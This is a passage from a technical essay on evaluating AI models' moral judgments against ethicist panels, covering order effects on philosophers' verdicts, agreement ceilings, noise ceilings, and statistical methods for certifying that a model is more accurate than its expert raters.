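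The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case preferring the certain option is reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem their participants saw, but answers there were closer to an even split. Some philosophers object that expertise with thought experiments shows in sustained theorising, which compares many cases and principles, and that quick questionnaire ratings leave this out. This is a fair defence of philosophy as a discipline, but a weaker defence of a panel of ethicists answering 200 short cases, because their task resembles the questionnaire.

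A better reason for caution is that the effects may not extend to most moral questions. Order moved the average rating of switching, which was close to the neutral point, by a full point, but moved the rating of pushing by only 0.3. The PhilPapers survey also found a strong order effect for the trolley problem. Among respondents who would not push the man, 84% would switch the trolley if that question came first and 67% if the footbridge came first. But Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions in both directions and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of comparisons.

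Order and wording effects can also be shared errors rather than noise. If every ethicist on a panel reads the footbridge case first, their verdicts on the trolley problem will tend to shift in the same direction. Giving each ethicist a random order turns much of this shift into noise, but the panel's average verdict will then fall between the averages for the two orders, and it may still be wrong.

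Giving every panelist the same wording can make a panel look more reliable, because it hides how much the answers depend on the wording. On the rescue problem, two philosophers would agree 67% of the time if both read the "die" version and 56% of the time if both read the "saved" version, but only 40% of the time if they read different versions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared groups and did not ask anyone the same question twice. The closest thing to a retest comes from the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020. The share who would switch the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, so at least 7% moved away from that answer. Most other positions shifted little. These are net changes, so people who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. Eleven years is also long enough for someone to change their mind for good reasons.

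### How the choice of cases changes agreement

Philosophers designed the trolley cases to divide people by separating moral principles that lead to the same judgment in ordinary life. Clinical ethics consultants also see a selected set of cases, since hospitals have little reason to seek advice when everyone already knows what to do.

Suppose that 97% of ethicists would give the same verdict on each easy case, such as whether it is wrong to steal a colleague's wallet, and that they would split 60–40 on each hard case. Two ethicists chosen at random would then agree 94% of the time on easy cases and 52% of the time on hard ones. Their overall agreement would be 90% on a test with 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones, but 56% on a test with 10 easy cases and 90 hard ones, although the ethicists are equally competent in both tests.

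Ethicists also disagree about some everyday questions. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) covers 198 ethicists' attitudes to eight mostly ordinary matters, including voting, replying to students' emails, keeping in touch with one's mother, and vegetarianism. Eating meat is as ordinary as any of these, yet Schwitzgebel and colleagues have reported that 60% of ethicists rate it negatively. This implies that two ethicists chosen at random would agree only about 52% of the time on whether it deserves a negative rating.

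No study seems to have measured how often ethicists agree on a random sample of the moral questions people face. They probably agree more on those than on trolley cases, because many everyday questions have obvious answers. Without such a study, a figure like "ethicists agree 70% of the time" depends on the choice of cases as much as on the ethicists.

### Are ethicists the right standard?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral expertise exists. C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer replied in "Moral Experts" (1972) that they do have an advantage, because they know the moral concepts, have practice in spotting bad arguments, and can spend their working hours gathering facts and thinking. He therefore expected them to reach sound conclusions more often than people without those advantages.

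Some evidence supports the part of this argument about reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups did. But their own experiments show that such skills do not protect people from being influenced by the order and wording of moral cases. Singer could still be right that ethicists judge better overall, because they may be as prone as others to this kind of error but make fewer errors of other kinds.

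Sarah McGrath has pointed out that we have no independent check on a moral expert comparable to checking a weather forecaster's record by waiting to see whether it rains. Michael Cholbi describes a related difficulty, which he calls the credentials problem. People who need moral advice lack the expertise to recognise who gives it reliably, so they may be unable to identify moral experts even if they exist.

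An evaluator recruiting a panel can't tell from credentials whether an ethicist's verdicts are correct. A doctorate and publications show only that the person knows the literature and can argue well. Choosing ethicists whose verdicts seem sensible doesn't solve this, because the panel would then reflect the evaluator's own moral views.

Disagreement also limits how accurate ethicists can be on average. If the footbridge case has a correct answer, at most 72% of the philosophers who chose a listed answer got it right. A model could therefore outperform the average ethicist on such cases without being especially reliable.

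Using ethicists still makes sense, but the reason depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator wants the range of views that people hold after careful thought, ethicists are good raters because they have thought about such questions more than most people. They do not need to be more accurate than others for this purpose, although they may not represent the considered views of people outside academic philosophy. If the evaluator wants the correct answer, Singer's claim needs to be true, and the evidence for it so far is indirect.

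### Schools of thought

Ethicists' verdicts can be partly predicted from their school of moral theory, so they are not independent draws from one pool. In the PhilPapers survey, philosophers who favoured consequentialism were more likely to say that one should push the man off the footbridge, with a correlation of 0.42. Sympathy for consequentialism therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in answers (0.42 squared), and there is plenty of disagreement within schools.

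Religious belief can matter more. The correlation between believing in God and considering abortion permissible was −0.65, equivalent to about 42% of the variation. Age and nationality had weaker associations. Younger philosophers were more likely to oppose eating both meat and animal products (a correlation of 0.27 with year of birth), and Americans were more likely to accept capital punishment (0.18).

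Bourget and Chalmers also looked for broader groupings across all 100 questions, most of which were not about ethics, and did not find large clusters of closely related views. Clustering therefore has to be checked topic by topic. On abortion, a panel recruited through a network of religious philosophers could have a different majority verdict from one recruited at a secular department. A model giving the same answers to both might agree with the first panel more often than that panel's members agree with each other, but agree with the second less often than its members do.

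## Does disagreement among experts cap the score a model can reach?

Disagreement among experts limits a model's score, but the limit is usually higher than the experts' pairwise agreement. It also depends on whether the evaluator compares the model with single experts, a majority verdict or an average rating. Many machine learning researchers believe that a model cannot agree with people more often than people agree with each other, but in the example with five ethicists, the model agrees with an ethicist on 74% of cases while the ethicists' pairwise agreement is 70%.

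### The belief and its counterexamples

The main hypothesis of Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, was that agreement among human raters limits how well a model can score. They trained models on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement both among raters and between models and raters. The Polish model peaked at 0.536, just below the raters' 0.571, and the Slovenian model at 0.459, just below 0.485. More training data did not help after that, as the hypothesis predicts. But the Bulgarian model reached 0.378, above its raters' 0.367, and a model for tweets about stocks slightly exceeded its raters' 0.438. Mozetič and colleagues argued that alpha is a poor guide to a task's difficulty when it is below 0.4, which covers the Bulgarian case but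 not the stock tweets. They noted that few of the stock tweets had two labels, and that the raters' alpha rose to 0.482 in later data.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between raters limits a system's score. They quote six papers that state it, none of which gives a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than their raters' agreement (a median of 0.84 against 0.75). Most of the system scores were F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. F1 is comparable with kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero, so some of the 20 differences may be smaller than they look.

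Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to test whether agreement between raters limits a model's score. Two simulated raters gave yes-or-no labels to cases that differed only in a number x. Each rater independently said "yes" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), so cases with x near zero were close calls and those with extreme values were nearly certain. The raters each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Then both raters and the model labelled 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.67 between the model and a rater and 0.58 between the two raters. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the raters.

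A second experiment was less favourable to the model. Richie and colleagues gave the raters different thresholds for saying "yes", varied how random their answers were, and hid some of the relevant information from the model. In half the settings they also made the model's answers random. The model still beat the raters in 46 of 54 settings. In all eight exceptions the model lacked information that the raters used, and in seven of them its answers were also random. Different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise closer to each rater than the raters were to each other.

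Simulated raters are much simpler than ethicists, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model can't score above the level of human agreement. That belief may have survived because models do tend to score higher where people agree more, and because most older models were too crude to match people at all. It has also had practical consequences. Richie and colleagues describe how researchers built a new test of word similarity in 2015 partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the older tests, which the researchers took to be the limit. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still calls human annotations "a clear upper bound on achievable performance".

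### Why a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

Suppose that on every case 70% of experts would give one verdict and 30% would give the other. Two randomly chosen experts agree if both are in the larger camp or both are in the smaller one:

0.70² + 0.30² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

If experts split 70/30 on every case, a model that always gives the majority view agrees with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen experts agree with each other 58% of the time. The model is 12 points ahead only because it never takes the minority side. An expert who takes the minority side on a case agrees with 30% of colleagues, which lowers the experts' average.

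The same happens with other splits. Pairwise agreement averages the scores of experts in all camps, while the model always gets the score of the largest camp. The two are equal only if everyone agrees or all the camps are the same size.

A score above pairwise agreement therefore shows only that the model tracks the consensus. The model could do that by learning which opinions are common, and its score would be the same if the minority were right about every case. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports AI judges whose kappa with human raters was as high as 0.813, slightly above the 0.801 between the humans, and offers two interpretations, both compatible with these kappas. The models may be filtering out human errors or ignoring legitimate minority views.

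Scoring a model against a majority verdict or an average gives the model a further advantage, because pooled answers are less noisy than individual ones. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and pairs of them chose the same label 57.6% of the time. An AI judge matched their majority label on 67.9% of the images. But the judge's lead was small when both it and the raters were compared with individual raters. Its weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the raters' average with each other was 0.53.

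The gap is larger in *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models rate scientific figures. Two human ratings were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the best model's rating was within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time. The paper warns that these percentages measure different things and that the model's score is not evidence that it checks captions at a superhuman level.

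### Ceilings for verdicts

The agreement ceiling is the highest score a model can reach against raters who disagree. If an evaluator compares the model with one randomly chosen expert, the best verdict on each case is the one the largest camp gives, and the model's expected score is that camp's share. The ceiling for a whole test is the average of these shares. For the five ethicists, who were unanimous on 80 cases and split 4–1 on 60 and 3–2 on 60, it is

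(80 × 1.00 + 60 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.60) ÷ 200 = 0.82

The model's score of 74% is above pairwise agreement but 8 percentage points below the ceiling of 82%. On the footbridge case, pairwise agreement among philosophers who chose a listed answer in the PhilPapers survey was 60%, and the ceiling was 72%.

The 82% ceiling applies only to these five ethicists and is probably too high for others, because each ethicist's own vote helps decide which camp is largest. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) handles this problem by calculating two bounds for groups of ten people who chose between pairs of sentences. The upper bound comes from predicting each person's choice from the majority of all ten, and the lower bound from the majority of the other nine. For the five ethicists, the upper bound is 82% and the lower bound is 73% if we break ties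 at random. The ceiling for ethicists outside the panel probably lies between the two, so the model may be less than 8 points below its limit.

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) estimated the highest score a model could reach when predicting lay moral judgments. They collected about 32,000 anecdotes from an online forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. They estimated the score of an ideal predictor that knows what share of the community would give each verdict but not how any particular person voted. Its F1, averaged over the five possible verdicts, was 0.707, far above the 0.490 that humans scored. On a simpler task, choosing the less ethical of two short actions, humans came close to the ceiling, scoring 0.804 against 0.846. The best F1 among the models they tested was about 0.31 on the anecdotes, so disagreement was not what limited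 those models.

The calculation is different when the evaluator uses the majority verdict of a panel. Assume that each case has a correct answer and that K experts, where K is an odd number, each find it with probability q, independently of one another. The probability that their majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(K, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(K − j), summed from j = (K + 1) ÷ 2 to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j experts from K. With three experts and q = 0.7, this is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. A perfect model matches the majority only when the majority is right, so it scores 78%. The table gives the scores for several panel sizes, still with q = 0.7.

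| Experts on the panel | Perfect model | Average panel member | Equally good expert outside the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 79% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% | 66% |

With three experts, the average panel member scores slightly higher than a model that is never wrong, because each member's own vote counts towards the majority. Outside experts, who don't have this advantage, score 17 points lower than the model.

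Calculating these ceilings requires q, which nobody can observe directly. *TripScore* (2025) infers it from pairwise agreement by assuming that raters err independently and at the same rate. With two possible verdicts, pairwise agreement is then q² + (1 − q)², so 58% agreement implies that q is 0.7. The paper's data had three options, and pairwise agreement of 71.7% implied that raters were right 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with them 60.3% of the time would be right 68.9% of the time.

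The calculation assumes that all disagreement is error. If 30% of ethicists hold a considered minority view, pairs of ethicists will agree 58% of the time, and the calculation will still give a q of 0.7, although nobody has made a mistake. *TripScore* checks its assumption by predicting how often all three raters agree, and the prediction is close to the observed 59%. This check doesn't work when raters choose between only two verdicts, because the rate of three-way agreement then follows arithmetically from pairwise agreement, whatever caused the disagreement.

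### Ceilings for ratings on a scale

When experts rate cases on a scale, evaluators usually correlate the model's ratings with the experts' average. Noise in that average lowers the correlation, an effect that psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = correlation with the noise-free average × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects differences between cases instead of noise. Even a perfect model's correlation with those averages can't exceed the square root of reliability, which researchers call the noise ceiling.

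To estimate reliability, researchers can split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. Each half is noisier than the full panel because it has fewer raters, so they correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r ÷ (1 + r). Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, did this for 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes looked. The halves correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a noise ceiling of about 0.72 (the paper prints 0.737). Their model's correlation of 0.262 was a little over a third of that ceiling. By their estimate, the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per scene, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

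*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), the closest recent example to moral ratings, compares models with surveys of social norms in different societies. Its average noise ceiling was 0.90, so sampling noise accounted for about a fifth of the variation between societies.

Using the correlation between two halves of a panel as the ceiling, without taking its square root, repeats the mistake about pairwise agreement. Noise in both halves lowers the correlation between them, but a model's correlation with one half is lowered only by the noise in that half. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) treats the correlation between halves as the limit for any model, which is 0.69 for ratings of how arousing images are. The square root of 0.69 is 0.83, so the true ceiling is at least that high and the models had more room to improve than the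 paper implies.

A model can also score far above human agreement and still be well below the noise ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used recordings of 130 English learners that about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62. The automated scorer reached 0.82, better than 81% of the raters. The noise ceiling was 0.99, because averaging so many ratings removes almost all the noise. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is the score of a typical rater, a useful benchmark that a model can exceed.

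Panels often have different numbers of ratings for different cases. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) therefore estimates the noise in each case's average rating separately, by dividing the variance of the case's ratings by their number. Subtracting the mean of these estimates from the variance of the case averages gives the noise-free variance. The ceiling on a model's score is the square root of the noise-free variance divided by the variance of the case averages. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels. In tests that split existing data in two, the predicted and observed correlations were both 0.80 for speech quality, but 0.26 and 0.30 for another speech dataset.

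Models can be noisy too, for example if they rate the same case differently on repeated runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) allows for this by multiplying the experts' reliability by the model's before taking the square root. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the ceiling falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

### Estimating ceilings case by case from a few raters

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the unavoidable error on each case when people label the emotion in a text. When a prediction is scored against a randomly chosen rater, the minimum error is 1 minus the share of raters who chose the most common label, or 30% for a 70–30 split.

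The paper also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that links this minimum to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a verdict is. If there are V possible verdicts with entropy H, the error rate e of any predictor must satisfy

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(V − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event that has probability e. For three verdicts with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 1.16 bits and the inequality gives a minimum error of about 29%. The exact minimum is 30%, so Fano's bound is correct but slightly loose. With only two verdicts, the last term is zero and the bound equals the smaller camp's share exactly. For "permissible" and "impermissible", Fano's inequality therefore adds nothing to the simpler calculation. Inoshita uses the exact minimum as the main ceiling and the entropy bound mostly to connect it with scoring against the whole distribution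 of answers.

Both calculations need the true shares, but a small panel tends to overstate the largest one. If ethicists in general are divided 50–50 on a case, a random panel of three can't split evenly, and its largest camp holds 75% of the votes on average. The apparent ceiling is therefore 75% instead of 50%. With five ethicists it is still 69%. For a true 70–30 split, the apparent ceiling is 79% with three ethicists and 75% with five.

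Inoshita's correction, a form of empirical Bayes estimation, first estimates how common near-unanimous and divided cases are in the whole dataset, then combines that estimate with the votes on each case. It therefore treats a 3–0 vote as evidence of broad agreement, not proof that everyone agrees.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the method. Inoshita applied several methods to GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 texts with an average of 3.4 raters each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the unavoidable error was 26% without correction and 39% under the method that corrected most. A widely used model had an error rate of 39%, which is 13 points above the minimum by the first estimate and at the minimum by the second. With yes-or-no labels for each emotion, the average unavoidable error still ranged from 2.7% to 11.2%, depending on the method.

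Careless answers add to the uncertainty by making cases look more divisive than they are. In 2021, Hashimoto, Bernstein and colleagues proposed separating people's stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistently each person answers. A similar adjustment lowered Inoshita's uncorrected estimate from 26% to 20%. The only conclusion that held under every method was that at least a third of the model's errors were unavoidable.

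Inoshita calculates the ceiling from one group of raters and scores the model against another, so that chance patterns in one group's votes do not affect both numbers. If a model still beats the ceiling, Inoshita treats the result as a sign of error, not of superhuman performance. This is right because no model can beat the true ceiling against randomly chosen raters except by luck. If a model seems to do so, it must have been lucky or had access to the test labels, or the ceiling must be too low or meant for another kind of scoring.

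### When the experts share an error

All these ceilings depend on how much experts disagree, so they don't account for errors that experts share. Splitting a panel in half doesn't reveal a shared error, because both halves contain it and it looks like real agreement. Cumlin's formula likewise assumes that raters' errors on the same case are uncorrelated.

Suppose nine experts are always right on half the cases, but each has only a 40% chance of being right on the other half because something about those cases is misleading. Their average accuracy is 70%, as in the table above. A perfect model would match their majority on only 63% of cases, rather than 90%. With three experts it would match on 68%, so a larger panel makes a perfect model look worse. A model that always picks the verdict that experts are most likely to give would match the nine experts' majority on 87% of cases, though it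 is right on only half of all cases. Xu and colleagues give conditions under which a model's score against pooled labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, but those conditions clearly fail for this second model.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's rescue problem shows how this could happen with real philosophers. Under the "die" wording 79% of them chose the gamble, and under the "saved" wording 68% chose the certain option. David Mandel argues that the wording changes what the options mean. If it doesn't, the right answer is the same both times. A model that gives the majority's answer under each wording agrees with a randomly chosen philosopher 73.5% of the time on average, the highest score possible. A model that always chooses the gamble scores 55.5%, and one that always chooses the certain option scores 44.5%. Both consistent models score below the rate at which two philosophers agree with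 each other, which averages about 62% over the two wordings. Scoring against the majority verdict of a very large panel would widen the gap, with 100% for the model that switches its answer and 50% for either consistent one.

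## Can a model be shown more accurate than the experts who supply the answers?

Xu and colleagues propose a method for showing that a model is more accurate than the average expert, even when nobody knows the correct answers. The experts' agreement with one another sets an upper bound on their average accuracy. Under certain assumptions, the model's agreement with their majority verdict sets a lower bound on its own accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the experts' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average expert.

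### The experts' maximum

Two experts who are both right about a case give the same verdict, so experts who often disagree can't all be right very often. For K experts with pairwise agreement A, their average accuracy is at most

√((1 + (K − 1) × A) ÷ K)

The expression under the root is the average agreement over all pairs of experts, including each expert's perfect agreement with themselves. For the five ethicists, whose pairwise agreement is 70%, the maximum is √((1 + 4 × 0.70) ÷ 5), or 87%.

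Xu and colleagues' proof assumes that an expert is at least as likely to be right when a colleague is right as when the colleague is wrong. This assumption is plausible when some cases are harder than others, but it may fail on a panel divided between opposed schools of thought, whose members are right about different cases. The formula holds without it. If a share p of the experts is right about a case, two experts drawn at random, with repeats allowed, are both right with probability p². Average agreement is therefore at least the average of p², which is never less than the square of the average p.

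Xu and colleagues also use a lower maximum, √A, which leaves out the self-pairs and gives 84% for the five ethicists. They present it as an approximation that gets closer to the proved maximum as panels grow, but it can be too low on small panels. If one expert is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on half the cases, so √A is 71%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%. Including the self-pairs gives 87%.

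### The model's minimum

The model's minimum is the share of cases on which it gives the majority verdict. In the running example this is 80%, below the ethicists' 87%. The method therefore doesn't certify the model as better, even though the model agrees with individual ethicists more often than they agree with one another.

Agreement with the majority is a valid minimum only if the model does well enough on the cases that the majority gets wrong. With two possible verdicts,

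model's accuracy = agreement with the majority + w × (2r − 1)

where w is the share of cases that the majority gets wrong and r is the share of those cases that the model gets right. If r is more than one half, the model is more accurate than its agreement suggests. If r is less than one half, it is less accurate. (With three or more verdicts, the model must be more likely to give the correct verdict than any particular wrong one.)

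Xu and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a majority that is right on 70% of cases and a model that is right on 80% of those and 60% of the rest. This model matches the majority on 68% of cases and is right on 74%. If it were right on only 40% of the cases that the majority gets wrong, it would match the majority on 74% and be right on 68%. Sharing more of the majority's mistakes would therefore raise the model's score against the majority's answers while lowering its accuracy.

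The estimate of a model's true accuracy can depend heavily on r. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a model matches 90% of an answer key that is itself 90% accurate. By the formula, the model's true accuracy is 100% if r is 1 and 80% if r is 0. In 2003, Lam and Stork proposed recovering a model's true accuracy by assuming that its mistakes are independent of the key's. In this example, that assumption would imply that the model is 100% accurate. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption unsafe because models may use different features of an item than people do, or process the same features differently.

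Xu and colleagues consider the requirement on r mild because even random guessing meets it. With two possible verdicts, random guessing is right on half the cases that the majority gets wrong, which just meets the requirement. But a model that has learned to predict people's answers can do worse than chance on those cases.

### The confidence score

Both bounds come from a limited number of cases, so luck can make the model's minimum too high or the experts' maximum too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits such errors. The chance that a share measured on N independent cases is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to shares that are too low. Xu and colleagues subtract an allowance t₁ from the model's minimum L and add an allowance t₂ to the square of the experts' maximum U, so that the adjusted bounds just meet:

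L − t₁ = √(U² + t₂)

The confidence score is 1 − exp(−2Nt₁²) − exp(−2Nt₂²), where t₁ and t₂ are the allowances for the two bounds. Increasing one allowance leaves less for the other, so a search finds the combination that gives the highest score.

In the running example, even a model that gave the majority verdict on all 200 cases would get a score of only about 87%. Its r would be 0, because it would repeat every mistake the majority made. The score accounts for chance in which cases were chosen, but not for chance in which experts were chosen or for the possibility that r is too low.

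### Results on shapes, film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues checked the method on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 computer-generated images. Their average accuracy was 84% for colours (Fleiss's kappa 0.60) and 54% for shapes (0.24). The method's maximum for the workers' accuracy was always above their real accuracy, and its minimum for the model's accuracy was always below the model's real accuracy. The stronger of two models, trained on 512 images, passed with more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. A weaker colour model was only slightly better than the workers, and its minimum stayed very close to their maximum.

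When the majority of workers was wrong about the colour, both models were always right. For shapes, the weaker model was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. These percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 images, so the evidence is limited. The conditions also favoured the models, which learned to detect objects in generated images and then counted them, so they had little opportunity to learn people's counting errors.

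The method was then applied to published results for two well-known language tasks, rating film reviews (SST) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

| Task | Test items | Raters per item | Raters' maximum | Maximum without self-pairs | Best model's minimum | Published confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 2,210 | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |
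| Film reviews, two grades | 1,821 | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentence pairs | 10,000 | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

Xu and colleagues concluded that some models were already superhuman on the last two tasks, but the published confidence scores use the maximum without self-pairs. With the proved maximum, the score for sentence pairs falls to about 71%, and the score for film reviews falls below zero, so the test gives no confidence for that task.

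The models date from 2020 or earlier, so these results are mainly of historical interest. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such benchmarks have serious limitations, which raise doubts about whether they compare people and models fairly.

### How large a panel of ethicists would have to be

Xu and colleagues did not apply their method to moral questions, but the calculation here does so using their formulas. It assumes that "permissible" and "impermissible" are equally often correct, that experts err independently and at the same rate, and that the model is never wrong. Under the formulas, the model's minimum accuracy is then the probability that the majority of experts is right. The table shows the smallest panel with an odd number of members that could certify this perfect model.

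| Accuracy of each expert | Kappa between experts | Smallest panel | Experts' maximum | Model's minimum | Cases for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 11 | 75.1% | 75.3% | About 680,000 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 5 | 81.5% | 83.7% | About 10,000 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 3 | 88.7% | 89.6% | About 55,000 |

Three experts who are each right 70% of the time can't show that even a perfect model is more accurate than they are, however many cases they judge, because the upper bound on their accuracy (85%) is above the lower bound on the model's (78%). With the smallest panels that can work, the gap between the bounds is tiny, and measuring it takes a very large number of cases. Adding experts reduces that number sharply. At 70% accuracy, it falls from about 10,000 cases with five experts to about 900 with seven and about 400 with nine. At 60% accuracy, 21 experts would need about 650 cases.

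Much of the requirement comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case. A normal approximation would require roughly 700 cases for five experts instead of 10,000. But a realistic model makes mistakes, which raises the number of cases needed. If the model is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the experts, five or seven experts with 70% accuracy can't certify it, and nine need about 5,700 cases.

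Ethicists' errors are unlikely to be independent, since they have read the same arguments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent raters a panel of n is worth when its members' errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

They applied this formula to ten AI judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.21 and found them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Nine ethicists with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 3.4, fewer than the five needed according to the table. This is only a rough guide because the formula measures the precision of an average, not how often the majority is right.

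### Would the model be right where the ethicists are wrong?

Shared errors can not only weaken the test but also make it certify the wrong model. In the earlier example, experts are always right on half the cases but each have only a 40% chance of being right on the other half, so their average accuracy is 70%. With 25 such experts, the experts' maximum is 88%. A perfect model would match their majority on only 58% of cases and fail the test. A model that always gives the experts' most likely verdict would match the majority on 92%. With a little over 2,000 cases, the method would certify that model as better than the experts with 95% confidence, even though the model is right on only half the cases.

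Language models may well resemble the imitator in this example. They learn by predicting text, so they tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training data, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If most writers make the same moral mistake, a model that predicts their writing well has learned the mistake too. Later training may not remove it, because the people who rate the model's moral answers may make the same mistake.

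We can observe such overlap where the answers are known. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday cause and effect. People were right 71% of the time, and people and models tended to fail on the same questions. For example, most people were wrong about whether a wagon moves when someone sitting in it pushes on it, and most models agreed with them. Across types of question, the accuracy of the model that best fitted the human data correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

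The best reason for optimism comes from the same data, in which two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87% while people scored 71%, and the models' answers resembled people's less. To score that much higher, the models must have got some questions right that people got wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models make similar types of error to people but are less affected by the order of questions. Since order also affects philosophers' verdicts, a model that reads each case separately may avoid some of their errors.

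It is unclear whether this advantage extends to ethics. Developers can check answers about wagons and train a model to get them right, but for contested moral questions they have only people's opinions to train on. The direct evidence on moral bias is also less encouraging. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a stronger omission bias than people in moral dilemmas. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer inaction even where acting would be no worse. If this bias is a mistake, models make it more often than people do, which is the opposite of what the method requires. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, a bias that people did not have. *A moral Turing test* reports that a scenario's framing shifts models' moral judgments in much the same way as people's.

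Cheung and colleagues compared models with ordinary participants, not ethicists, who may be less prone to omission bias. But ethicists were as susceptible as other academics to the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. An evaluator who wants to use Xu and colleagues' method for moral questions therefore needs evidence that r is above one half.

### Estimating each expert's accuracy without an answer key

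The Dawid–Skene model estimates the correct answers and each rater's accuracy together. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows who is right. The model assumes that each case has one hidden correct answer and that, for each possible correct answer, each rater has a fixed probability of giving each verdict. An ethicist might, for example, condemn 90% of the acts that are really impermissible and 20% of those that are really permissible.

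A computer finds the best-fitting values by alternating between two steps. It usually starts by treating majority verdicts as provisional answers and uses them to calculate how often each rater errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until the values barely change.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose one ethicist is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and both answers are equally common. If the reliable ethicist says "permissible" and the other two say "impermissible", the odds in favour of "permissible" are

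(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4

so "permissible" has a probability of 80%. An evaluator can include an AI model as one more rater and compare its estimated accuracy with the ethicists'. Skorski and Landowska's comparison of language models with human annotators on moral content builds on this approach.

The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Under that assumption, only the correct answer can make raters agree, so the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose three of five ethicists belong to one school and always give the same verdict. The best fit then treats their shared verdict as correct every time and attributes all the errors to the other two. If the school is wrong on 30% of cases, so are the estimated answers, and an AI model that follows the school will seem nearly perfect.

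We also can't use the method to find out whether the experts are accurate. When only two verdicts are possible, we can reverse every correct answer and change each rater's accuracy from 70% to 30% without changing how well the method fits the data. Researchers choose between the two solutions by assuming that raters are right more often than not. This assumption is reasonable for most medical records, but for moral questions it is close to Singer's claim about moral expertise, which is disputed.

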